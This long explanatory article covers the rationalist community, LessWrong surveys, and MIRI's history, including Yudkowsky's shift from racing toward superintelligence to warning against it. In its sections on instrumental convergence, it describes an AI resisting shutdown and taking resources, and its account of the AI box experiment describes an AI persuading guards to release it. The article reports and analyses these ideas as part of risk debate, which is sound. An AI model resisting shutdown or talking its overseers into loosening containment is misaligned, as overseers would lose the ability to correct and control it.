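# The Rationalist Community, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Politics of Advanced AI

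## What the rationalist community believes and who belongs to it

The rationalist community is a movement of people who try to reason more accurately and to act on what they conclude. It grew up in the late 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong and later Slate Star Codex (since 2021 Astral Codex Ten), and many of its members live in the San Francisco Bay Area. It keeps no membership list. The movement is unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Outsiders know it mostly for the belief that artificial intelligence much smarter than people could wipe out humanity, which its members were discussing years before most scientists or governments paid attention. Its oldest institution, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, now wants governments to halt progress towards such AI by treaty.

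Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, explained the movement's name in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009). He used it to mean both epistemic and instrumental rationality. Epistemic rationality means making your beliefs more accurate, the way a mapmaker corrects a map against the ground. Instrumental rationality means achieving what you value, which can include other people's welfare. Philosophers use the second term in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, a person has it insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Yudkowsky counted hunches and feelings among the things a person can reason with, so neither kind of rationality requires suppressing emotion.

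He took his standards from mathematics, using probability theory for belief and decision theory (the study of how to choose among options) for action. Nobody can follow either in full because the calculations for most real problems are far too large. He wrote that this is why there is a whole website rather than one page of axioms, since people have to learn where their own judgement goes wrong.

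One of his examples is a mistake that psychologists have found in experiments. Some people rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more likely than "Bill plays jazz", although two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. The organiser of the LessWrong community survey of December 2024 tested the site's own readers for this mistake. Half of them gave separate probabilities for certain Trump tariffs (36.4% on average) and for certain federal spending cuts (23.1%). The other half gave the probability of both together, and their average was 25.9%, higher than the average for the spending cuts alone. The gap is small enough to be noise, but the result gives little sign that reading LessWrong cures the error.

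### Updating on evidence

When rationalists say they have "updated", they mean that they have changed the probability they assign to a claim by the amount that new evidence warranted. Bayes's theorem determines how large the change should be, and Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* teaches it with a medical example.

Among forty-year-old women who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. This 1% is the prior, the probability before the evidence. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of the women who don't. A woman who tests positive wants to know how likely she is to have cancer.

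Take 10,000 such women. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, but about 950 of them test positive too. So 1,030 women have a positive result and only 80 of them are ill, which is 7.8%. That is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. As a formula:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

Most doctors in the studies Yudkowsky cites answered 70% to 80%. They mistook the test's hit rate for the answer and forgot how rare the disease is. The test result was good evidence, since it made cancer nearly eight times as likely, but the starting probability was very low.

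This is uncontroversial where somebody can count cases, as epidemiologists do to find out how common breast cancer is. Nobody can do that for whether a new kind of machine will destroy the people who built it, so a rationalist's starting number there is a judgement. Two people who both follow the rule perfectly can reach very different estimates because their starting numbers were far apart.

### From a 5% chance to a top priority

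Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Rationalists mainly fear that a company or government will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

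The decision theory that Yudkowsky recommends is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. By this calculation, a 5% chance that advanced AI kills everyone comes to 400 million expected deaths, since about 8 billion people are alive. That is 400 times as many as from a disease certain to kill a million people, though most people would take 5% to mean "probably not" and think no further about it.

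Ahmed (2023), part of a Princeton team that studied the AI safety field, described this kind of reasoning from the outside in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*. She traced it to utilitarian philosophy and found effective altruists using it to compare pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some of them also count the people who might live in the far future, a concern called longtermism, which raises the stakes by many orders of magnitude.

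A big risk is only worth spending money on if the money reduces it. If $100 million of research lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99%, it would save 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, at a cost of $125 each. On paper that is extraordinarily cheap, which is roughly why people who see a 5% chance of extinction make reducing it a top priority.

The standard objection is that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous outcome gives absurd answers. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. You don't believe him, but you can't quite put the chance at zero, and however small you make it, he can raise the number of lives until the calculation favours paying. Almost everyone thinks you should keep your money, so something must be wrong with strict multiplication.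 People have proposed capping how much any outcome can count, ignoring chances below some threshold, or believing promises less the bigger they are. None of these proposals has won general agreement.

The obvious reply is that 5% isn't tiny, and that people insure their houses against much less likely disasters. This seems right about the danger, if the 5% is anywhere near correct, but it's a weaker defence of any particular remedy. The imaginary $100 million bought a one-in-ten-thousand change that nobody could ever observe, and one donor or one career would achieve far less. At that scale the argument again depends on multiplying a very small, uncheckable number by a very large one.

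### Who is who

People most often confuse the rationalists with effective altruists (EAs), who try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) dates the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Rationalism is mainly about how to think, whatever one's goals, while effective altruism starts from the goal of doing good. Effective altruists began with causes such as global poverty and animal welfare, and many later turned to AI. The movement also has wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI by October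 2023, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023).

Rationalists and effective altruists are hard to separate socially. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession* (2023) called the two groups "distinct but overlapping" and described members of both in the Bay Area working together, investing in one another's companies and sharing houses. But many rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists. When the December 2024 LessWrong survey asked respondents whether they were, 26% said yes, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no.

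MIRI is a rationalist organisation by origin, and Yudkowsky is so prominent that outsiders can easily mistake MIRI's views, including its demand for a halt, for the whole community's. Rather than call for a halt, many EAs went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nolan and Forlini explain that these EAs believe AI could do enormous good as well as enormous harm, and that many of them want to work on making it safe. Among LessWrong readers surveyed in 2024, 47% did not count themselves as part of the AI alignment community.

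The campaign groups include ControlAI, which began in London and lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is best known for its open letters. PauseAI organises protests and calls for a temporary pause. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023. Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller, who head its American and British branches, have backgrounds in effective altruism and AI safety, though Elmore has become increasingly critical of both.

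These groups quarrel with one another and with the people they came from, so a person can want AI stopped and still despise the rationalists. PauseAI says Stop AI exists because PauseAI's leaders refused to let Stop AI's eventual founders carry out illegal protests. Stop AI has since criticised Yudkowsky, and one of its protesters stormed the stage at an effective altruism conference to abuse a speaker. According to Transformer, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters was Émile Torres, a philosopher who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult" and helped popularise the label TESCREAL for a supposed bundle of movements that includes effective altruism and rationalism.

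The demonstrations have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, attended a march outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

Some safety staff at the AI companies are EAs or rationalists, and some are neither. Ahmed heard Sam Bowman, a computer scientist then on leave at Anthropic, say that most people advocating AI safety came from these communities, but she also found a growing number of newcomers with no ties to them. Safety staff tend to ask for milder measures than MIRI does. On 28 July 2026, about 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling on the government to slow automated AI development. Others have quit. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted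 Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz also observed that the people who talk openly about extinction are usually former employees, because the companies discourage current ones from doing so, mostly through cultural pressure.

Opponents tend to treat all of this as one thing. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account, presents the employees' letter, the non-profits that helped to organise it and the donors behind those non-profits as parts of one premeditated effective altruist effort. The groups do have overlapping friendships and funders, but this doesn't establish that everybody is working to one plan, and their public positions differ too much for that to be the natural reading. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*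 (2026), Josh Marshall, the founder of the political site Talking Points Memo, called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of absurd ideas, but warned that this doesn't show AI to be safe.

Effective accelerationists are on the opposite side of the debate and want AI to advance as fast as possible. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) distinguishes them from the "tech right", which opposes regulation for similar reasons but cares more about American dominance over China.

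### What the surveys show

The best figures on both communities come from surveys they run on themselves. These are from the LessWrong survey of December 2024 and the EA Survey of the same year:

| | LessWrong survey 2024 | EA Survey 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 279 | 2,078 |
| Median age | 31 | 31 |
| Men | 81% | 69% |
| Women | 12% | 26% |
| White | 82% | 75% |
| Politics | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat, 5% conservative | 70% left or centre-left, 12% centre, 7% libertarian, 4.5% right |

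The political questions differed between the two surveys, so the bottom row allows only a rough comparison. Still, libertarians are far more common on LessWrong, and conservatives are scarce in both groups. More than half of the LessWrong respondents worked or studied in computing, and about 78% called themselves atheists.

Astral Codex Ten has a much larger readership. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes it, received 5,975 responses to his reader survey in early 2025. In *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), he reported that 7.4% of respondents had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% the year before.

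These figures don't show how many rationalists there are. The LessWrong survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The movement can't have shrunk and grown that much, and the organiser blamed the last drop partly on having publicised the survey less. Adding the different samples together would count some people twice. In *2022 Survey Results* (2023), 48% of the LessWrong respondents had also filled in that year's Astral Codex Ten survey.

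The people who answer community surveys aren't a random sample. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the site's front page, and the organiser refused to believe this was true of users in general. Surveys of effective altruists have the same problem. *Demographics*, by Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, warns that many members never respond and that response rates probably differ between groups. Nobody has a true headcount to correct the sample against.

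Comparisons with the general public also need care, because surveys can ask different questions about AI. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025), the organiser of the LessWrong survey, who writes as Screwtape, compared the public's answers about losing jobs with Astral Codex Ten readers' answers about existential risk, which at first made the readers seem less worried about AI than ordinary Americans.

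Surveys are a better guide to what rationalists believe than their online posts. Alexander remarked that whenever he writes about crime, his comment section fills with demands for maximum toughness. But when he surveyed his readers as a whole, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

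## The 1990s to 2008: from building superintelligence to warning against it

The rationalists' worries about AI began among people who were looking forward to it. In the 1990s, transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from limits such as ageing and death, gathered on an email list called Extropians. Yudkowsky joined it as a teenager. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson also posted there, and both later became important in the debate about AI.

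Yudkowsky was gripped by the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than they could, and those machines would design better ones still. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that every gain would reveal new ways to improve, and that people would soon be far behind. Others called this event the Singularity, a word that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made popular. In *The Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

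Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that he found Vinge's idea in a library book and knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. At seventeen, he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). It offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. When another member worried about the danger, he replied in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that some generation would eventually have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to put it off.

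He did not assume that people would survive. In *Re: Singularity of another kind* (1998), he wrote that he would defer to a superintelligence's moral judgement even if he knew this would mean humanity's death. Assuming that life has a meaning at all, he gave a 98% probability that the Singularity was a good thing and only a 40% probability that human awareness was.

Bostrom objected that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that knowing what is good doesn't make anybody do it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives that put great value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this exactly the wrong answer. He argued that nobody could foresee where a fixed set of values would lead, and that a careless definition of "human" might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to change anything about themselves, even their boredom. He wanted to program the machine to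 seek correct answers to moral questions, and thought it would be immoral to ensure it was kind to humans. Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that safeguards could help, such as a clause letting people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic vote. He added that people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because they want to survive.

Bostrom was right that intelligence does not guarantee good conduct, and Yudkowsky was right that values are very hard to write down. Yudkowsky's later argument that AI is dangerous depends on both claims.

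### A plan to build it by 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out how to reach the Singularity. The first step was a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would soon give people weapons capable of destroying humanity. He believed a friendly superintelligent AI could prevent that, so it had to be built before those weapons. Volunteers would write the core program as open-source software, and businesses would help develop it because it would find bugs and make programming cheaper.

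He also told supporters to be ready to fight any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. In 2023 his institute began asking governments for a worldwide halt.

Truthdig's hostile article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* lists among his failed predictions that the Singularity would come in 2021, later revised to 2025, and that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. In the plan, at least, he was less definite, presenting 2010 as a deadline to aim for and allowing that both technologies might develop more slowly. He still underestimated how hard AI would be, and he was ready to risk a great deal on that guess.

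Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins provided the initial money. MIRI (2024) says its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yet the purpose recorded on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This wording suggests there was already some doubt about the assumption, since nobody would need to make an AI friendly if intelligence brought morality by itself.

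### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky traced the doubt to his concern for his funder, Brian Atkins. As he told it in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he had reasoned that if anything is truly right, a superintelligence will discover it and do it, and if nothing is, no outcome matters. But in 2000 it occurred to him that Atkins would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless, and Yudkowsky did not want to betray him. So he started to design a backup morality for the machine, in case it didn't find one for itself. He thought this was a minor fix, but it forced him to consider, for the first time, how anyone would write a moral goal into a program.

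At first he treated this as insurance. The real break came in late 2002, while he was writing a science fiction story about a device that brought about a chosen outcome without thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he described how this led him to the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. Natural selection is one example, though it works blindly, while people steer by planning. A planning machine needs a model of what each action would lead to and a rule for scoring the results (a utility function). It then picks the action with the best score, but nothing in this process ensures that the scoring rule is a good one.

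He looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers and stored energy, with no use for them.

These accounts date from about six years after the events. Yudkowsky admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. The old emails, however, confirm his original position and show that Bostrom had given him much of the answer in 1998, four years before he accepted it.

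In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled realising that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. AI researchers often told him that if they paused for safety, someone more careless would finish first, an argument he had used himself. He now thought that people who made this argument found it easier to imagine losing a race than killing everyone by mistake. He also thought that a dangerous design was just as deadly even if someone else was working on a worse one.

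The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a small group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that engineers can't add friendliness as a separate part, because the purpose of the whole machine is to do the right thing. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in arriving first with a plan that ends badly. Nesov's reply seems right as advice to a single project, but it doesn't answer Legg's objection, because one group's restraint doesn't restrain the others.

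Yudkowsky still wanted to build superintelligence, but only once he knew how to do so safely. Timelines records that from 2007 the Institute's stated mission included developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can handle any sort of problem. In 2008 the Institute gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed to build such an AI.

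### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI with benevolent goals. A polite AI would not necessarily qualify, nor would an obedient one, since people can give terrible orders. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) analysed how a machine's psychology might differ from a person's and what sort of goal system would make the machine benevolent.

An obvious alternative is to keep the machine locked up and only talk to it. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 with the AI box experiment, a text conversation in which he played the imprisoned AI and a volunteer played a gatekeeper determined not to release it. Three gatekeepers let him out, in March 2002, July 2002 and 2005. He later said he had lost two further games, and he never published the transcripts. A few secret games can't show how often real guards would fail, but they are evidence against assuming that no guard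 could be persuaded.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a friendly superintelligence. The proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, and you know the diamond is in box B, you should give him box B. In the same way, the AI would extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree, or cohere, and hold back where they conflict.

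This would spare the programmers from writing a complete moral code and stop them from imposing their own. Yudkowsky also hoped it would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. He kept his old idea that the machine should look for moral answers, but now it would look for them in what people would want.

The proposal has serious problems. Nobody knows how to compute what billions of people would want if they were wiser. The answer might depend on which facts they learned first, or on whether children and animals count. People's wishes might diverge as they learned more, which would leave the AI with little to do. And if the result horrified everyone alive today, it would be hard to tell whether the error was in their judgment or in the program. Yudkowsky joked that the paper had gone out of date within two days. It is best read as a description of a goal for AI, since it doesn't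 explain how to achieve it.

### Intelligence without human values

Yudkowsky's fullest case from this period is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. He opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In his account, they imagine a machine with a human mind and expect it to grow kinder as it grows wiser, or to rebel out of resentment.

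A chess program illustrates why neither follows. It searches through possible moves and picks those that lead to the highest score, and its programmers give a high score to winning. If they reverse the score, the same search will pick moves that lead to a loss. A faster computer will make the program better at losing, but it won't change the goal back to winning. Bostrom later named the general claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

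Some philosophers resist this because they think that anyone who truly understands a moral duty must feel moved to act on it. If they are right, a superintelligence that understood ethics would behave well. Yudkowsky had believed something like this in 1997. But a machine could predict every moral judgement people would make, and explain each one perfectly, while still choosing its actions by a different standard. The economist Bryan Caplan, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about AI doom, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan 2016).

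The thesis doesn't show that a real AI is likely to have bad goals. That depends on the people who build it, and in the chapter Yudkowsky distinguished two ways they could go wrong. They could choose the wrong goal, or they could fail to give the machine the goal they chose. He illustrated the second with a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did very well, but someone then noticed that the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. It had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably apocryphal, but a real system can pass every test its makers give it and still have learned something other than what they intended.

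### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to doubt that most mistaken goals would be harmless. He argued that almost any goal makes certain intermediate steps useful, such as getting more resources, avoiding being switched off, protecting the goal from alteration and becoming more capable. Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence.

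A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. It would calculate none if someone turned it off, and it would stop calculating them if someone gave it a new goal. Suppose it expects to produce 1,000 units of output if it keeps running and nothing if it doesn't. Removing a 1% risk of shutdown then raises its expected output by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so it will remove the risk whenever doing so uses up less than 10 units of output. It would do this even if it didn't fear death or dislike the person at the switch. At the extreme, it could turn the matter in people's bodies, and in everything they depend on, into computers.

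Omohundro described these behaviours as tendencies that would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. The argument is weaker for modest goals than for unlimited ones. A machine that has to make one cup of tea gains little from taking over the planet, although it could keep checking the tea if it were never certain that it had finished. A weak machine that needs people will usually do better by cooperating with them. The danger is greatest when an AI has an open-ended goal and enough power to ignore everybody else, which is why Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at such length whether an AI could gain that power quickly. Yudkowsky's 2025 book restated the argument for a general audience.

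### Could one project outrun the world?

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split, on average, k further atoms, so the reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of only 1.0006, which meant that the reaction took about 1,150 rounds of splitting to double, but those rounds took only two minutes. The team had stacked uranium and graphite for weeks without a self-sustaining reaction before a little more material produced one. Yudkowsky thought that years of slow progress in AI could likewise be no guide to what came next once each improvement led to more than one further improvement.

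But Fermi had measured k as the pile grew, and nobody could measure its equivalent for AI. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would take off suddenly on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson had started two years earlier. People call this the foom debate, after a made-up noise for a sudden take-off.

Hanson began from economic history. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. He thought the next change might bring doublings within weeks, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because useful ideas leak, rivals copy them, and firms buy from one another what they can't make themselves. He also thought that intelligence consists mostly of a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills, which no small team could assemble alone. Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, the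 inventor of the computer mouse, who had set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make people better at building tools. Engelbart's group achieved a lot, but it didn't take over the computer industry.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not been recursive enough because they left their users' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that did the thinking. He also argued that human brains are about three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same layout, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. If a fairly small evolutionary change in brain design could make that much difference, a few insights might put one AI project far ahead before anyone could copy it.

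A simple equation shows where they disagreed. Let I be an AI's ability and suppose that it improves itself at the rate

dI/dt = c × Iᵃ

where c is a constant and a measures how much extra ability helps it to find the next improvement. If a is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is exactly 1, doublings take the same time, like compound interest. If a is greater than 1, they get shorter and shorter, and on paper ability becomes infinite at a definite date. A real machine would run into physical limits first, but it might have gone a very long way by then. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called for each side to commit itself to curves of this kind so that historical evidence could rule some out. The equation doesn't settle everything, though. Hanson could grant a high value of a for the world economy and still deny that any one project would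 have it to itself.

Later progress in AI has given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some evidence for their views. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple general method could overtake centuries of accumulated human skill very fast. Hanson answered that success at one board game was little evidence about the whole range of human abilities. The chatbots that followed fit Hanson's picture better in one way, because they learned from an enormous stock of human writing. But much the same kind of neural network also handled translation, programming and mathematics without a separate design for each, which fit his picture worse. Hanson had also thought that computer copies of human brains would probably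 come before AI of human ability, but nobody is close to making such a copy.

On the main question, Hanson has been closer to right so far. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, helped by published research, staff who change jobs and chips bought from the same suppliers, and none of them is a small team. But the 2008 debate was about what happens when AI does most of the work of improving AI, and for most of the time since then, people did that work. AI companies now use their models to write code and help with research on the next ones, so the evidence that would decide between the two men is only beginning to arrive. Even if Hanson is right, that would not make AI safe, because many companies could lose control of their machines at about the same time.

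### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

While these arguments went on among a few hundred people online, the Institute was looking for money and a bigger audience. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and an early investor in Facebook, offered to match donations up to $100,000, and supporters gave enough to receive the full match. He joined the Institute's board of advisors in February 2006. Timelines describes him, and later his foundation, as an important source of the Institute's funding until 2015.

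Thiel also backed the Singularity Summit, a public conference that he, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Kurzweil was the best-known optimist about the Singularity, and Bostrom spoke about risks. The organisers also invited sceptics, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The 2007 speakers included Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The Summit became annual and gave the Institute a stage alongside established scientists, but most of the programme was not about making AI safe. Singularity University, a company offering courses on new technology, bought the Summit in December 2012. Joshua Fox praised the sale, saying the event had always been off-topic for the Institute.

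In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4, an email list for transhumanists started in 2000, that the Institute needed extremely bright programmers. He also hoped to attract them by writing a book about how to think rationally. He instead wrote the blog posts now known as the Sequences, but most of their readers never worked on his AI.

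## 2009 to 2021: a blog becomes a movement with ties to donors and AI companies

Yudkowsky took up teaching because he was disappointed in the people he hoped to recruit. LessWrong's own history of the site describes his frustration, in the early 2000s, with members of his email list who couldn't follow reasoning he found obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes's theorem and failed, then went mostly quiet to work on AI himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach the thinking skills he believed AI safety research needed. He planned to return to research once a community could carry on without him.

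Yudkowsky chose this order because he thought people might get only one try at superintelligence. They would have to settle many questions by argument alone, with nothing to warn them if they were fooling themselves. An engineer with a wrong idea about bridges, by contrast, can build a model, watch it fall down and try again. But clever people may go most badly wrong when they can't test their reasoning, and it isn't clear that any amount of training fixes that.

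He did most of this teaching on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, from November 2006. *Timeline of the rationality community* lists two Oxford academics, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, among its early contributors. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, where anyone could register, write and vote on what others wrote. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. Yudkowsky asked LessWrong users not to discuss the Singularity or artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the first couple of months, because he wanted the site to be about reasoning.

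### What the Sequences teach

The Sequences are several hundred short essays, most of them from 2006 to 2009, on subjects ranging from psychology and evolution to quantum physics. MIRI published them as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. Many of the ideas come from other people, especially the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

An early lesson is that a belief should lead you to expect particular observations. Two people can argue for hours about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it, while agreeing that the air vibrates and that nobody has the experience of hearing anything. They expect the same observations, so they are only arguing about what the word "sound" means.

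Yudkowsky also attacked arguments that treat every possible result as support. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, since it suggested that they were saving themselves for a coordinated attack. But sabotage would obviously have counted against them too. Probability theory rules this out. For a claim H and a possible piece of evidence E,

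P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Your confidence in a claim now must equal the average of the confidence you would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so the results can't all raise it. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a secret network of saboteurs exists. The chance of seeing something that looks like sabotage by now is 50% if the network exists and 5% if it doesn't. Seeing apparent sabotage should raise your 30% to about 81%, and seeing none should lower it to about 18%.

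Another essay warns against choosing a conclusion first and looking for arguments afterwards. The arguments may contain many true statements, but the conclusion is only as reliable as whatever made the person choose it. This standard is awkward for Yudkowsky, who hoped his students would end up working on AI.

In *Rat Traps*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Sheon Han admired what Yudkowsky had achieved without finishing high school, and found his step-by-step style satisfying at its best. But he thought it also led Yudkowsky to reinvent existing ideas and talk down to people. By 2024 Han found the blogs that imitated Yudkowsky full of stock phrases and citations of one another, and thought the community was turning into a fandom more than a cult. Only about a quarter of the readers LessWrong surveyed in 2013 had read all of the Sequences, the community's founding texts.

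### Harry Potter and the workshops

More of them had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published online in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts determined to investigate magic scientifically.

On the train there, he sets Hermione a puzzle from a real psychology experiment. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and she has to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most people try something like 10, 12, 14, hear that it fits, and after a few more successes announce that the numbers go up by two. The actual rule is only that each number must be bigger than the last. They could have discovered their mistake by trying a set that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 10.

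In the 2013 survey, 400 of the 1,636 respondents (24%) said this story had brought them to LessWrong, more than any other route. According to *Timeline of the rationality community*, several of MIRI's larger donors also first came across the institute through the story. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker, recommended spending $28,000 on copies of it for winners of mathematics olympiads.

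The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught rationality in person. It grew out of a summer camp in 2011 and took its name in 2012. Its workshops lasted about four days and cost several thousand dollars. In one exercise, participants imagined that their plan had already failed, asked what had probably gone wrong, and changed the plan until failure would surprise them. In another, two people who disagreed looked for a further question whose answer would change both their minds, and argued about that instead.

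It's hard to know whether any of this worked. In 2015 CFAR published a study that compared participants' answers before a workshop with their answers a year later and reported improvements. But the study had no control group, and people who pay thousands of dollars to improve themselves may well improve anyway. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000, plus $304,000 for a summer programme for teenagers. At the end of that year CFAR announced that it would focus on improving people's thinking for the sake of AI safety.

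CFAR's teaching of reasoning was in tension with its recruiting for AI safety, because a school of reasoning ought to accept whatever conclusions its students reach, and recruiting required a good number of them to reach the same one. CFAR's staff could answer that they sincerely believed clear thinking led to that conclusion. But a student who heard about AI risk at a workshop, from admired teachers and among friends who already believed in it, had reasons to agree besides the arguments.

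### Slate Star Codex, the Bay Area and the quiet years

By the time CFAR was running regular workshops, LessWrong's best writers had begun to leave. Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex in February 2013, and much of the community's attention shifted there. He wrote about psychiatry, politics and statistics for people who would not have visited a forum about Bayes's theorem. He closed the blog in 2020 in a dispute with the *New York Times* and returned the next year with a new one, Astral Codex Ten.

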